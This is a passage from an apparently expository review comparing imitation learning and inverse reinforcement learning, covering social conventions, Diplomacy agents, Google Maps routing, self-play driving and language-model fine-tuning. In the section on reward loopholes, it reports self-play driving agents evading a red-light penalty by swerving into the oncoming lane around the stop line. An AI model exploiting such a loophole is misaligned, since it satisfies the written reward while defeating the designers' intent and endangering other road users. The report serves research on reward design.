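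*Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) trained two learners together with a similar reward and found a different kind of equilibrium, in which one agent went straight and the other stepped aside. The roles depended on which agent happened to find its goal first. This equilibrium can arise when there is room for one agent to prevent the collision by stepping aside. An agent does best to step aside if the other goes straight, and has no reason to leave its line if the other steps aside. Two agents that had each learned to go straight in separate training runs would collide if paired.

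### A preference or a best response

People may pass on the right because they like to or because everyone else does. A liking for the right is a preference and belongs in the reward. Keeping right because others do is a *best response*, the best action given what others do, and it depends on facts about other people that the learner has to infer from their behaviour.

The two readings can fit the same recordings equally well. Let $q$ be the share of other people who keep right. Let $x$ be the advantage of keeping right when the other person keeps right, and $y$ the advantage of keeping left when the other person keeps left. If people choose with some randomness, as in maximum entropy IRL, then

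$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})} = qx - (1-q)\,y.$$

In a country where 98% of people keep right, the left-hand side of the equation is $\ln 49 \approx 3.89$. The equation has two unknowns, and each reading gives a solution.

| Reading | $x$ | $y$ | Keeps right where 98% do | Keeps right where 2% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 3.89 | −3.89 | 98% | 98% |
| Best response | 4.05 | 4.05 | 98% | 2% |

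The two agents behave identically in their home country. In a country where people keep left, the agent with the preference collides in about 96% of its encounters, while the one that responds to others collides in about 4%, the same rate as a local.

A learner can easily mistake a convention for a preference. If it treats other people as moving obstacles, as the worked example did, it can explain why everyone chooses the same side only by assuming they prefer that side. An engineer can also build the preference in, as Chen and colleagues did with their penalty regions, and a robot trained that way would probably keep right even in a country where people keep left. A policy cloned from walkers in the first country would make the same mistake, unless its input showed which way the other person was moving and its recordings included enough people on the wrong side.

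A mild preference does little harm if the agent can also predict what others will do. With $w = 2$ and a collision penalty of 100, a walker who knows that everyone keeps left will keep left too, because that avoids a collision and adds a penalty of only 4.

### Inferring rewards from several agents

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this ambiguity is general. Their example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or each catch a hare alone. A learner that sees both hunt the stag can conclude only that neither would gain by switching to hares while the other hunts the stag. It learns nothing about the rewards when the other hunts hares. One reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes hunting the stag the best choice whatever the other hunter does, so the two would not need to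 coordinate. Similarly, a learner that sees a group always keep right in the corridor can conclude that $x$ is not negative but learns nothing about $y$.

Occasional lapses from the convention help, because they show how people fare when others depart from it. In Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt example, both players choose with some randomness, one more than the other, and the learner knows how random each player is. The two players' choices then give two equations, which are enough to recover the equivalents of $x$ and $y$ and rule out the misleading rewards. In general there are still more unknowns than equations, because a reward depends on all the agents' actions together, while each policy describes only one agent's actions.

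They also show that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant in a two-player zero-sum game if the reward is a sum of separate parts, one for each player's action. That assumption would suit the corridor poorly, because it makes the advantage of keeping right the same whatever the other walker does. The learner would have assumed the preference reading before seeing any data.

Two recent papers deal with competitive games. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) recovers the whole set of rewards that fit, because the true reward may not be unique. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) does not assume that the learner knows how randomly the players choose. It proves that the learner can recover both the degree of randomness and the reward if it knows the dynamics and the size of the reward. The players' choices must also vary enough to separate the features, and the players can't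 all choose completely at random.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, separate what an agent wants from what it expects others to do. Their model scores each of an agent's actions by its long-run value, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the others' actions:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = E_{a_{-i}\sim\mu_i}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big].$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $\mu_i$ for agent $i$'s beliefs about them. These beliefs play the same role as $q$ in the corridor. The learner assumes that each agent correctly expects the behaviour in the recordings, then fits the rewards without inferring the beliefs separately. It doesn't need a model of the dynamics or practice in the environment.

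The researchers tested the method on three simulated games. In one game, two agents could each collect their own gems for 1 point or cooperate on a shared gem for 6. The demonstrators averaged 3.58 points, the new method 2.95, and two earlier methods 2.59 and 0.52. The inferred rewards also correlated better with the true ones. But the researchers tested the learned policies on the same games the demonstrators played, so the tests do not show whether the rewards would carry over to a group with another convention.

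Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to five pairs of mice that got a reward only when both went to the same zone. In each pair, one mouse led and the other followed. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on where they were, and the followers' on being close to their partner. Some of the followers' apparent preference for closeness could be a way of getting the reward, because the researchers modelled the reward as a sum of separate terms for each mouse's position and the distance between them. The actual rule, that both mice must be in the same zone, does not fit that form. The researchers also say that the inferred rewards are not uniquely identifiable and are unreliable in situations the recordings don't cover.

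### Finding a group's convention from a few observations

A learner with the right reward still has to find out which side people keep to in a new country. If it keeps a running count and has already seen 98 of 100 people keep right at home, it needs to see 97 people keep left before left becomes the majority in its count.

The learner can learn much faster if it assumes that every country has a convention that 98% of people follow. A person is then 49 times as likely to keep left in a left-keeping country as in a right-keeping one. Even if the learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the convention is to keep right, seeing two people keep left is enough to make a left-keeping convention more likely. It can learn this by watching other people pass each other, without risking a collision.

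Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, use the same assumption in games with far too many equilibria to list. They start from *self-play*, in which agents train by reinforcement learning, playing each other in a simulator. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as Go, a policy from any equilibrium is safe against any opponent. In a coordination game, self-play can find a convention that works perfectly in training but fails with everyone else.

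Their method, *observationally augmented self-play* (OSP), adds some imitation. Each agent $i$ maximises

$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(a\mid s),$$

where $J_i$ is its expected return with its training partners, $D_i$ is a small set of recorded states and actions from the group it will join, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The second term is the log loss from behavioural cloning with its sign reversed.

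In one test, ten agents drove around a grid and could see only their own surroundings. They earned 1 point for each goal they reached, lost 5 for hitting another agent and lost 0.1 for hitting a wall. Over 20 training runs, self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and on the right. The researchers placed a newly trained agent among nine agents from an established group. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten roles, were enough for OSP to find the group's convention. A clone trained on the same 20 observations did badly, because those observations don't show how to reach a goal or avoid a crash. OSP learned those skills from the reward and needed the observations only to choose a side.

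In a second game, a speaker told a listener which of three landmarks to go to, using any of 20 symbols, which allows 6,840 possible languages. Cloning was enough for the speaker, whose policy only had to match three landmarks with three symbols. Cloning failed badly for the listener, who also had to navigate, while OSP did well with relatively few observations.

The third game was a stag hunt on a grid, with 1 point for a plant and 5 points each for catching the stag together. Agents trained by self-play never learned to hunt the stag, because hunting isn't worthwhile until the partner hunts too. With a moderate number of observations of partners who did hunt, agents trained with OSP often learned to join them, and they did better than two agents trained together without observations.

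A few observations can have such a large effect because they change where self-play ends up. Suppose ten walkers each pick a side at random and then take turns switching to whichever side most of the others use. If four start on the right and six on the left, all ten end up on the left. If observations first move two of the walkers on the left to the right, all ten end up on the right. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes this as enlarging the convention's "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which self-play reaches it. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a version of this for games in which agents have more reason to follow a convention the more closely others follow it.

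These results depend on the right reward, a good simulator and a group that is in equilibrium. The groups in the tests consisted of other artificial agents, almost all trained on the same reward as the newcomer. People are less consistent, and their rewards may differ from the simulator's.

### Staying close to human play

Researchers have tested a related idea with people in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and give their orders simultaneously. They usually need each other's help to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so conventions matter because players have to signal their intentions through their moves.

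Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first clone a policy $\tau_i$ from human games. During play, their agent looks for a policy that scores well without straying too far from the clone:

$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the other players' policies are fixed and action $a$ has value $Q(a)$, the best policy is

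$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

In the corridor, suppose the cloned policy keeps right 98% of the time. If the planner scores both sides equally, the agent also keeps right 98% of the time. Now suppose a bench makes the right-hand side 8 points worse. With $\lambda = 1$, the odds of keeping right fall from 49 to $49e^{-8} \approx 0.016$, and the agent goes left 98% of the time. With $\lambda = 10$, it still keeps right 96% of the time. A suitable $\lambda$ lets the agent follow the convention when little is at stake and depart from it when there is a good reason. The convention is in $\tau$ and not in the reward, so for another country an engineer would replace $\tau$ and keep the reward.

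In Diplomacy with $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the clone. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored higher and predicted human moves better than a planner without the penalty. Two agents trained mainly by self-play predicted only 29% and 38% of human orders. In chess and Go, adding planning to a clone made it stronger and better at predicting human moves, and in chess its predictions improved most for strong players. This suggests that a copied policy misses some of the planning that people do.

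In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same objective during self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. To predict the other players, it uses a range of values for $\lambda$, because some people follow habit more than others. It uses a low value to choose its own moves, so it treats human habits mainly as something to predict and respond to. The researchers entered two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent.

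| Agent | Use of human games | Average score (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None, self-play only | 13% ± 3% |
| BRBot | Trained as a best response to a clone | 23% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, weaker pull towards the clone | 26% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, stronger pull towards the clone | 27% ± 4% |

An equal share would be about 14%. All four agents were trained to win the same game, so DORA's low score is good evidence that the right reward alone is not enough. DORA had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with. The scores are too close to show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot, but Diplodocus also led clearly in a larger set of games among artificial agents, by 28–29% to 18%.

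Starting from human play is not enough either. In those same games, an agent that began as a clone and then trained by unrestricted self-play scored 15%, only slightly more than DORA's 13%. It drifted away from human play as it trained.

### When someone departs from the convention

Recordings of a convention mostly show people following it. They rarely show how people react to someone who breaks it, though those reactions may keep the convention in place.

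Suppose people at a doorway take turns because anyone who pushes in gets blocked. Nobody pushes in, so the recordings show only people taking turns. A group of robots could copy every recorded action exactly and still step back when someone pushes in, instead of blocking them. As long as everyone waits, the robots do just as well as the people. But someone who pushes in now gets through sooner, and can gain this way every time they use the door.

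Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, make this precise for a coordinator that recommends an action to each agent, as a navigation app does for drivers. The *value gap* is the most that any agent loses under the copied recommendations compared with the expert's, if everyone obeys. *Regret* is the most that any agent could gain by disobeying:

$$\text{Regret}(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i}\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i) - J_i(\sigma)\big],$$

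where $\sigma$ is the coordinator's policy, $\phi_i$ is a way for agent $i$ to deviate from it, and $J_i$ is that agent's expected total reward. The *regret gap* is the copied policy's regret minus the expert's.

They prove that a coordinator can match the expert's behaviour perfectly, with every state and joint action occurring exactly as often as under the expert, and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the task. In their proof, one agent can deviate to reach a state that the expert's recommendations never lead to. The recordings contain nothing about that state, so the learner could not work out what to recommend there even with unlimited data.

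Inferring a reward in the usual way doesn't solve this. Practice can protect a single IRL learner from compounding error, but with several agents it shows only where a deviation leads, not how the expert would have responded. Even if the expert visits every state at least occasionally, Tang and colleagues give cloning and IRL the same guarantee, which becomes very weak when some states are rare. A learner could instead infer each agent's reward and compute a new equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by deviating. But recordings of one convention don't determine those rewards, and the computed equilibrium could be a different convention from the group's.

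Tang and colleagues propose two remedies. MALICE gives more weight to recordings of the states that deviations would lead to, which works only if the recordings include all of those states. BLADES extends DAgger by letting agents deviate and asking the expert what to do next. Both have to account for every possible deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states.

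Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, avoid that exponential growth. They study two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and measure the *Nash gap*, which is how much the players could gain by deviating. They prove that, for any method that learns only from recordings, there are games where this gap never closes, even with unlimited recordings and known dynamics. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) likewise warns that a small imitation error doesn't show how far the copied policies are from an equilibrium.

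Asking the expert closes the gap, but it can take a great many questions. One of the methods from Freihaut and colleagues needs up to 16 times as many questions to halve the gap, and it must also be able to compute the best response to any policy. The other doesn't need that ability, but the bound on its questions grows 256-fold. The number of questions matters less in an open corridor, where hardly anyone gains by leaving the convention, than at a doorway or a motorway merge, where people compete to go first. To learn how people defend their place there, researchers would have to send someone to push in and record what happens.

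## Direct comparisons in simulation, route planning and driving

A fair comparison between copying a policy and inferring a reward would give both learners the same demonstrations and the same information about the new context, then change one thing at a time. Researchers can get close to this in small artificial problems, but in large systems the learners usually differ in several ways at once, and engineers have often written the reward by hand.

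### A hundred random problems

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked directly whether it is worth estimating a reward function. They started with theory. Suppose a clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the demonstrator meets. They proved that its expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

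$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. This resembles Ross and Bagnell's bound, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of the horizon $T$.

The only comparable result they knew of for IRL was for a method called SCIRL. It trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions from long-run feature totals, then uses the classifier's weights as reward weights. SCIRL's bound contains the same kind of term, multiplied by a factor that can be well above 1, plus another term for mistakes in estimating the totals. In theory, then, estimating a reward seemed only to add errors.

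This is weak evidence for cloning, because the two bounds measure different things. The bound for cloning limits the loss under the true reward, while SCIRL's limits how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy under the *inferred* reward. A reward of zero everywhere would score perfectly on the second measure. Both bounds are also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, an error rate of 1% gives a bound of $200\,R_{\max}$, which is the largest possible gap between two policies. More recent theory is more favourable to IRL. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee for an IRL method similar to the one Foster and colleagues proved for cloning, as long as the environment stays the same and the candidate rewards can explain the expert well.

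Piot and colleagues generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. Each action led at random to one of 2 to 5 next states. The learner received one recording of the best policy, 50 to 500 steps long. Its score was the share of the demonstrator's return that it lost, averaged over all starting states. They compared a classifier that copied actions with SCIRL and a second IRL method, which also received 50 short recordings of random behaviour. Both IRL methods planned with the complete and correct dynamics, which the classifier did not receive.

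The researchers repeated the experiment with three kinds of true reward. They also tested each learner after changing the transition probabilities, and added a perfect copy of the demonstrator's policy from before the change for comparison.

| True reward | Same dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| A random number for every state and action | Cloning did best as the recording got longer | The old policy still worked well, and cloning was the better choice |
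| Zero for at least 98% of states and actions | IRL improved, and cloning got slightly worse | With enough data, IRL beat the perfect copy |
| A random number for every state, whatever the action | IRL did best | IRL beat the perfect copy, and needed less data to do so |

The kind of reward matters because it determines how far ahead the demonstrator has to look. Suppose each state has seven actions, each with its own reward drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the seven has an average reward of about 1.35, so an agent can do well by taking the best action in each state without considering where it leads. A clone that makes a mistake loses a little reward and finds similar rewards in the next state. The IRL learner has to estimate hundreds of rewards from one recording.

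If the reward depends only on the state, all seven actions earn the same immediate reward, and one is better than another only if it leads to better states. A single mistake can then take the clone away from the good states for many steps. The reward is also simpler, with one number per state instead of seven.

Some of IRL's advantage probably comes from having access to the dynamics. The classifier kept a separate score for every state and action, so it had no basis for choosing an action in states missing from the recording. A planner with a model of where every action leads can plan a route from those states to others whose reward IRL has learned.

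The change in dynamics was like the electrician's visit to the two rooms, but milder. Each action could still lead to the same next states, but with different probabilities. More recordings could not improve the perfect copy, so its losses came entirely from following an outdated policy. These losses were small when every action had its own reward, because the action with the best immediate reward stayed the same. They were large with the other two kinds of reward, because an action that used to lead to a good state might now rarely do so. The IRL learners could plan again with the new probabilities.

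This result supports Ng and Russell's claim more directly than most, since no method that only copies the old policy could have matched it. But the conditions were ideal, because the planner knew the new probabilities exactly and the problems were small enough to solve exactly. A learner that had to estimate the new dynamics would lose some of the advantage, and could lose all of it if the estimate were poor enough.

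### Changing colours, shapes and layouts

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built a set of tests that change one aspect of a scene at a time. A simulated robot with a gripper moves around a flat workspace with coloured blocks and goal regions. One task is to push a block into the opposite corner, and another is to sort blocks by colour. For each of eight tasks, the learners received ten human demonstrations, all from the same starting arrangement. A perfect performance scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0.

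The main comparison was between behavioural cloning and GAIL.

| Test | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Everything shifted slightly | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |

GAIL did slightly better in every test except the one with new colours, where it kept 38% of its original score and behavioural cloning kept 61%. Neither method could handle a new layout. In a task that required moving one wrongly coloured block, the robot drove along much the same arc wherever it started. With new colours, the learners sometimes froze or moved in the wrong direction.

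So adversarial imitation helped a little, but these scores are almost no evidence of whether a learned reward transfers. GAIL leaves no reward to optimise in a new arrangement, so the researchers tested its trained policy unchanged, and part of its lead may come from practice during training. They also tried apprenticeship learning but could not get it to perform well on most tasks. Unlike Fu and colleagues with AIRL and Szot and colleagues with BC-IRL, they did not optimise an inferred reward again in the new arrangements.

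The robot's view affected results on the layout test more than the choice of method did. By default, the picture moves and turns with the robot. When Toyer and colleagues used a fixed view of the whole workspace instead, the score on new layouts fell from 0.14 to 0.04 for cloning and from 0.22 to 0.03 for GAIL. In a task that requires driving into a goal region, policies with the moving view tended to turn until the region was centred in the picture and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. The moving view amounts to a good choice of features, and here it helped copied behaviour generalise without any reward.

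An inferred reward might also have failed when the colours changed. The researchers chose starting arrangements from which a person could work out the goal, but a person does this using assumptions about what matters that a network lacks. If the block in every demonstration is red, a flexible reward function can fit the recordings by scoring the position of red objects, and it would then give no guidance when the block is blue.

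### Routes in Google Maps

Route planning suits reward learning unusually well, because the road map gives the dynamics and the destination changes with every request. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned a reward for each road segment from the trips of people navigating with the app. The same rewards apply to every destination, as in Ziebart and colleagues' model of taxi drivers.

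As on the 100-cell grid, a table of rewards is smaller than a table of actions, but here the difference is far larger. With about 200 million states and three turns at each, a table of rewards has 600 million entries, while a policy table that covers every destination has $1.2 \times 10^{17}$. Google can also calculate the reward of every segment once, store the results and use a fast search to find the best route for each request. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every route, which the researchers considered too slow for many online services.

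The study used about 110 million routes for training and trips from different dates for testing. One baseline was the route with the shortest predicted travel time. Another added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. In nine test cities, the study measured how often the recommended route exactly matched the driver's.

| Reward | How engineers obtained it | Routes matched exactly |
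|---|---|---|
| Travel time | Written | 40.3% |
| Travel time with penalties | Written | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | Learned | 45.5% |
| Neural network | Learned | 46.3% |
| Separate number for each segment | Learned | 49.3% |
| Network plus a number for each segment | Learned | 50.3% |

Worldwide, the last of these matched 49.6% of drivers' routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of about 16%. The relative gain was about 24% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested only in the smaller set of cities. The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less than the form of the reward function. With the largest reward function, a version of Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method reached 50.1% for cars.

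The most accurate reward, which has a number for each road segment, has 360 million parameters across all regions, while the weighted sum has 3,900. The extra parameters can correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The demonstrations included drivers going through it, so the learner gave that segment a large bonus. This bonus improves routes to any destination beyond the gate but provides no information about roads elsewhere.

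Barnes and colleagues also applied rewards learned in one region to another, and accuracy dropped, which they take as evidence of local preferences. Their learned rewards therefore transfer well to new destinations on familiar roads but less well to new regions. The hand-written penalties are simple enough to apply anywhere, though they match drivers' choices less often.

The comparison shows that a reward learned from drivers beats one written by hand, on the same map and with the same search. It includes no cloned policy, so it doesn't show whether IRL beats cloning. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, describes cloning as appropriate for predicting the next road or activity when conditions stay close to the recorded ones, and reward learning as especially attractive when part of the reward should stay the same while destinations, networks or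 constraints change. It also advises testing whether the reward stays the same across environments, and the drop between regions shows why this is needed.

### Adding a reward to a cloned driver

A car needs much more than a map to plan, because it also has to deal with other drivers. Most of the large driving experiments use a reward that engineers wrote, so they can show what a reward adds to imitation but not whether a machine could have inferred that reward.

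Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, adds a cloning term to the expected return in a simulator, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did to help agents find a group's convention. The written reward covers only safety, so the car has to learn everything else about good driving from the recordings. It loses points when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and loses more as it gets closer.

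The researchers used a classifier to rank ten-second scenes by how likely a collision or near miss would be. They trained each method on the hardest 10% of scenes and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road.

| Method | What it learns from | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Progress compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
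| MGAIL, similar to GAIL | Recordings and practice | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | Written reward and practice | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | Recordings, written reward and practice | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than cloning. MGAIL achieved about half of the improvement over cloning without a written reward, by practising in the simulator and matching the human drivers. Across all scenes, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC. A written reward therefore helped most where recordings were scarce, as the researchers had expected.

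BC-SAC gained this extra safety but covered only 88% of the distance that the human drivers did, because its reward function penalised closeness to other vehicles and included no term for progress. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety, but a large one made the car less safe.

The tests took place in the same city under the same traffic rules, so the main change was from common situations to rare ones. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 happened because another road user ran into the car after it had departed from the recording, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. Real drivers might have braked in some of those cases. The table may understate the benefit of the written reward, since a policy that behaves differently from the human driver is more likely to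 get in the way of traffic that can't react.

### Driving without human data

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used no recorded driving. They trained one policy to control every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. Agents earn points for reaching their goals and for staying centred in and aligned with their lane. They lose points for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh accelerations. Each agent receives its own weights for these rewards and penalties as input, so some drive cautiously and others sometimes run red lights. Agents can't see each other's weights or destinations, so they have to prepare for others to behave unpredictably.

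Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres on eight artificial maps with only 136 kilometres of lanes in total. The researchers randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored the maps to add variety. They then tested the policy on three driving benchmarks without further training. It beat the best previous system on each, including systems designed or trained specifically for that benchmark.

The maps, the other drivers' behaviour and the quality of the observations all changed between training and test. The policy did not use its reward to replan in these new contexts. It could handle them because it had trained on a huge range of situations, which the written reward made possible without anyone demonstrating the right action in each one.

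One benchmark includes cities where people drive on the left. Unlike walkers who have to discover a group's convention, the agents did not have to work out from other drivers which side to use. This is mainly because the lanes on the map already have a direction, and the reward encourages each agent to align with its lane. Mirrored training maps probably helped as well.

These results do not isolate the effect of using a reward. Gigaflow's policy had far more experience, through simulation, than any recorded dataset could provide, and some of the planners it was compared with were designed by hand. The two benchmarks based on real recordings are also easier for a policy new to them than real traffic would be, because a simple car-following rule controlled the other vehicles.

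Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, but in that test the other drivers were copies of the same policy, with weights that put safety first. Agents that cooperate well with their own copies may not cooperate well with people, as in the board game Diplomacy. The policy scored 0.62 on a measure of how closely behaviour matches recorded human traffic, ahead of several models that had learned from human data. The researchers did not test it on real roads.

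### Loopholes in a written reward

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to deploy their car. On one set of routes in the CARLA simulator, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. They used networks a tenth of the size and 57 to 630 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500, so scale could explain much of the gap. But they also reviewed individual failures, and several stemmed from the reward.

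Agents lost points for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers watched, the car moved into the oncoming lane and drove round the end of the line. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. Human recordings would contain few examples of driving round the line, so a clone would be unlikely to learn it, whereas a learner that optimises a reward can find it by trial and error.

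The agents also developed their own rules about priority. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Removing the lines from the agents' view changed the result in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid crashes but not who should go first. Two copies of the policy can settle who goes first, but a human driver on the side road would not expect the car on the main road to give way.

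An extra penalty could close the red-light loophole. Priority rules are harder, because an engineer can't write a reward for giving way properly without a way to recognise it, and the researchers have not yet found a general one. They suggest more specific rewards for some rules and learning from human drivers for others.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving data this takes. Their reward is 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They first cloned a policy from a small amount of recorded driving, then trained a new policy by self-play with a penalty for departing from the clone, much as Bakhtin and colleagues did in Diplomacy.

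In the main test, one car used the learned policy while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The researchers counted the collisions the car caused.

| Method | Human driving used | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a clone | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with a clone | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with a clone | 3 hours | 0.6% |
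| Self-play with a clone | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| SMART, an imitation model | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| SMART, an imitation model | 30 hours | 3.3% |
| SMART, an imitation model | 52 days | 1.6% |

The combined method, trained on half an hour of recordings, caused fewer than half as many collisions as the imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings. This is the most direct evidence here that a reward can replace demonstrations. The recordings seem to play the same role as the few observations in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, by selecting one style of driving from many that would earn the reward. After that, more recordings made little difference.

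The human data also made the car less aggressive. Agents trained by self-play alone finished a scene in 38 steps on average, often by squeezing through narrow gaps, while those trained with the clone took 64. The discount factor rewards early arrival, but people are usually happy to arrive a little later. With the clone, only 2% of the remaining at-fault collisions involved a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for self-play alone.

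The car left the road more often with the half-hour clone, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6% without it. The imitation model still resembled human traffic most closely, with a realism score of 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the combined method and 0.680 for self-play alone. The half hour includes only the recorded driving that the clone copied. Self-play also used maps, starting positions and destinations from a large collection of recorded real scenes.

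The test scenes were new but came from the same dataset. The other drivers changed more, from copies of the policy during training to recorded people in the test. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) warns that policies trained by self-play often overfit to their own patterns of behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this problem by using a large model of human driving to provide part of the reward during self-play. That part is learned from people, but it measures how human an action looks rather than inferring what the driver wanted.

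### From Boston to Singapore

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested a much larger change of context. They cloned a policy from driving in Boston and ran it in Singapore, where road layouts differ and traffic keeps left. Without adaptation, it reached its destination in 42% of scenes.

They then trained the policy in a simulator built from Singapore's road map, speed limits and typical traffic density. The policy gained 1 point for reaching its goal, lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road, and was penalised for straying too far from the Boston clone. This training used no recordings of anyone driving in Singapore. The policy's success rate rose to over 90%, and its realism score, measured against Singaporean drivers, rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

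The adapted policy had the advantage of training on Singapore's roads. The reward made this possible because the goal of reaching a destination safely is the same in both cities, even when the right way to turn at a junction is different. The policy kept useful habits from the clone and used the map to determine which side of the road to drive on. It would still have to learn local customs that the map doesn't show, such as how small a gap drivers will accept when they merge, from observing people in Singapore.

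The researchers wrote the three reward terms themselves and did not compare them with a reward inferred from the Boston recordings. To infer one, they would have had to separate the drivers' wish to avoid collisions from their habit of driving on the right, and every Boston recording contains both.

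## Fine-tuning language and robot models: demonstrations against rewards

Developers of large language models face the same choice. They first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it for particular uses by training it either to copy good answers or to optimise a score.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is behavioural cloning. Engineers collect prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of each recorded token given the text before it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A typical objective is

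$$\max_\pi \; E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before RL. The second term penalises moving away from that model, as in the Diplomacy agents. The score $r$ comes either from a learned reward model or from a *checker*, a program that tests whether an answer is right.

In one card game, the player has to make 24 using each of four cards once. Suppose the cards are a jack, 7, 4 and 3, and jacks count as 10. Both $10+7+4+3$ and $(10-4)\times(7-3)$ are correct. A checker gives them the same score, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of whichever one is in the demonstrations. If jacks count as 11 instead, the first expression gives 25, and a correct answer is $(11-3)\times(7-4)$.

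### New rules and new pictures

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on this game and a navigation task. They gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial SFT, then continued training from that point with either RL or more SFT, with the same amount of computation for each.

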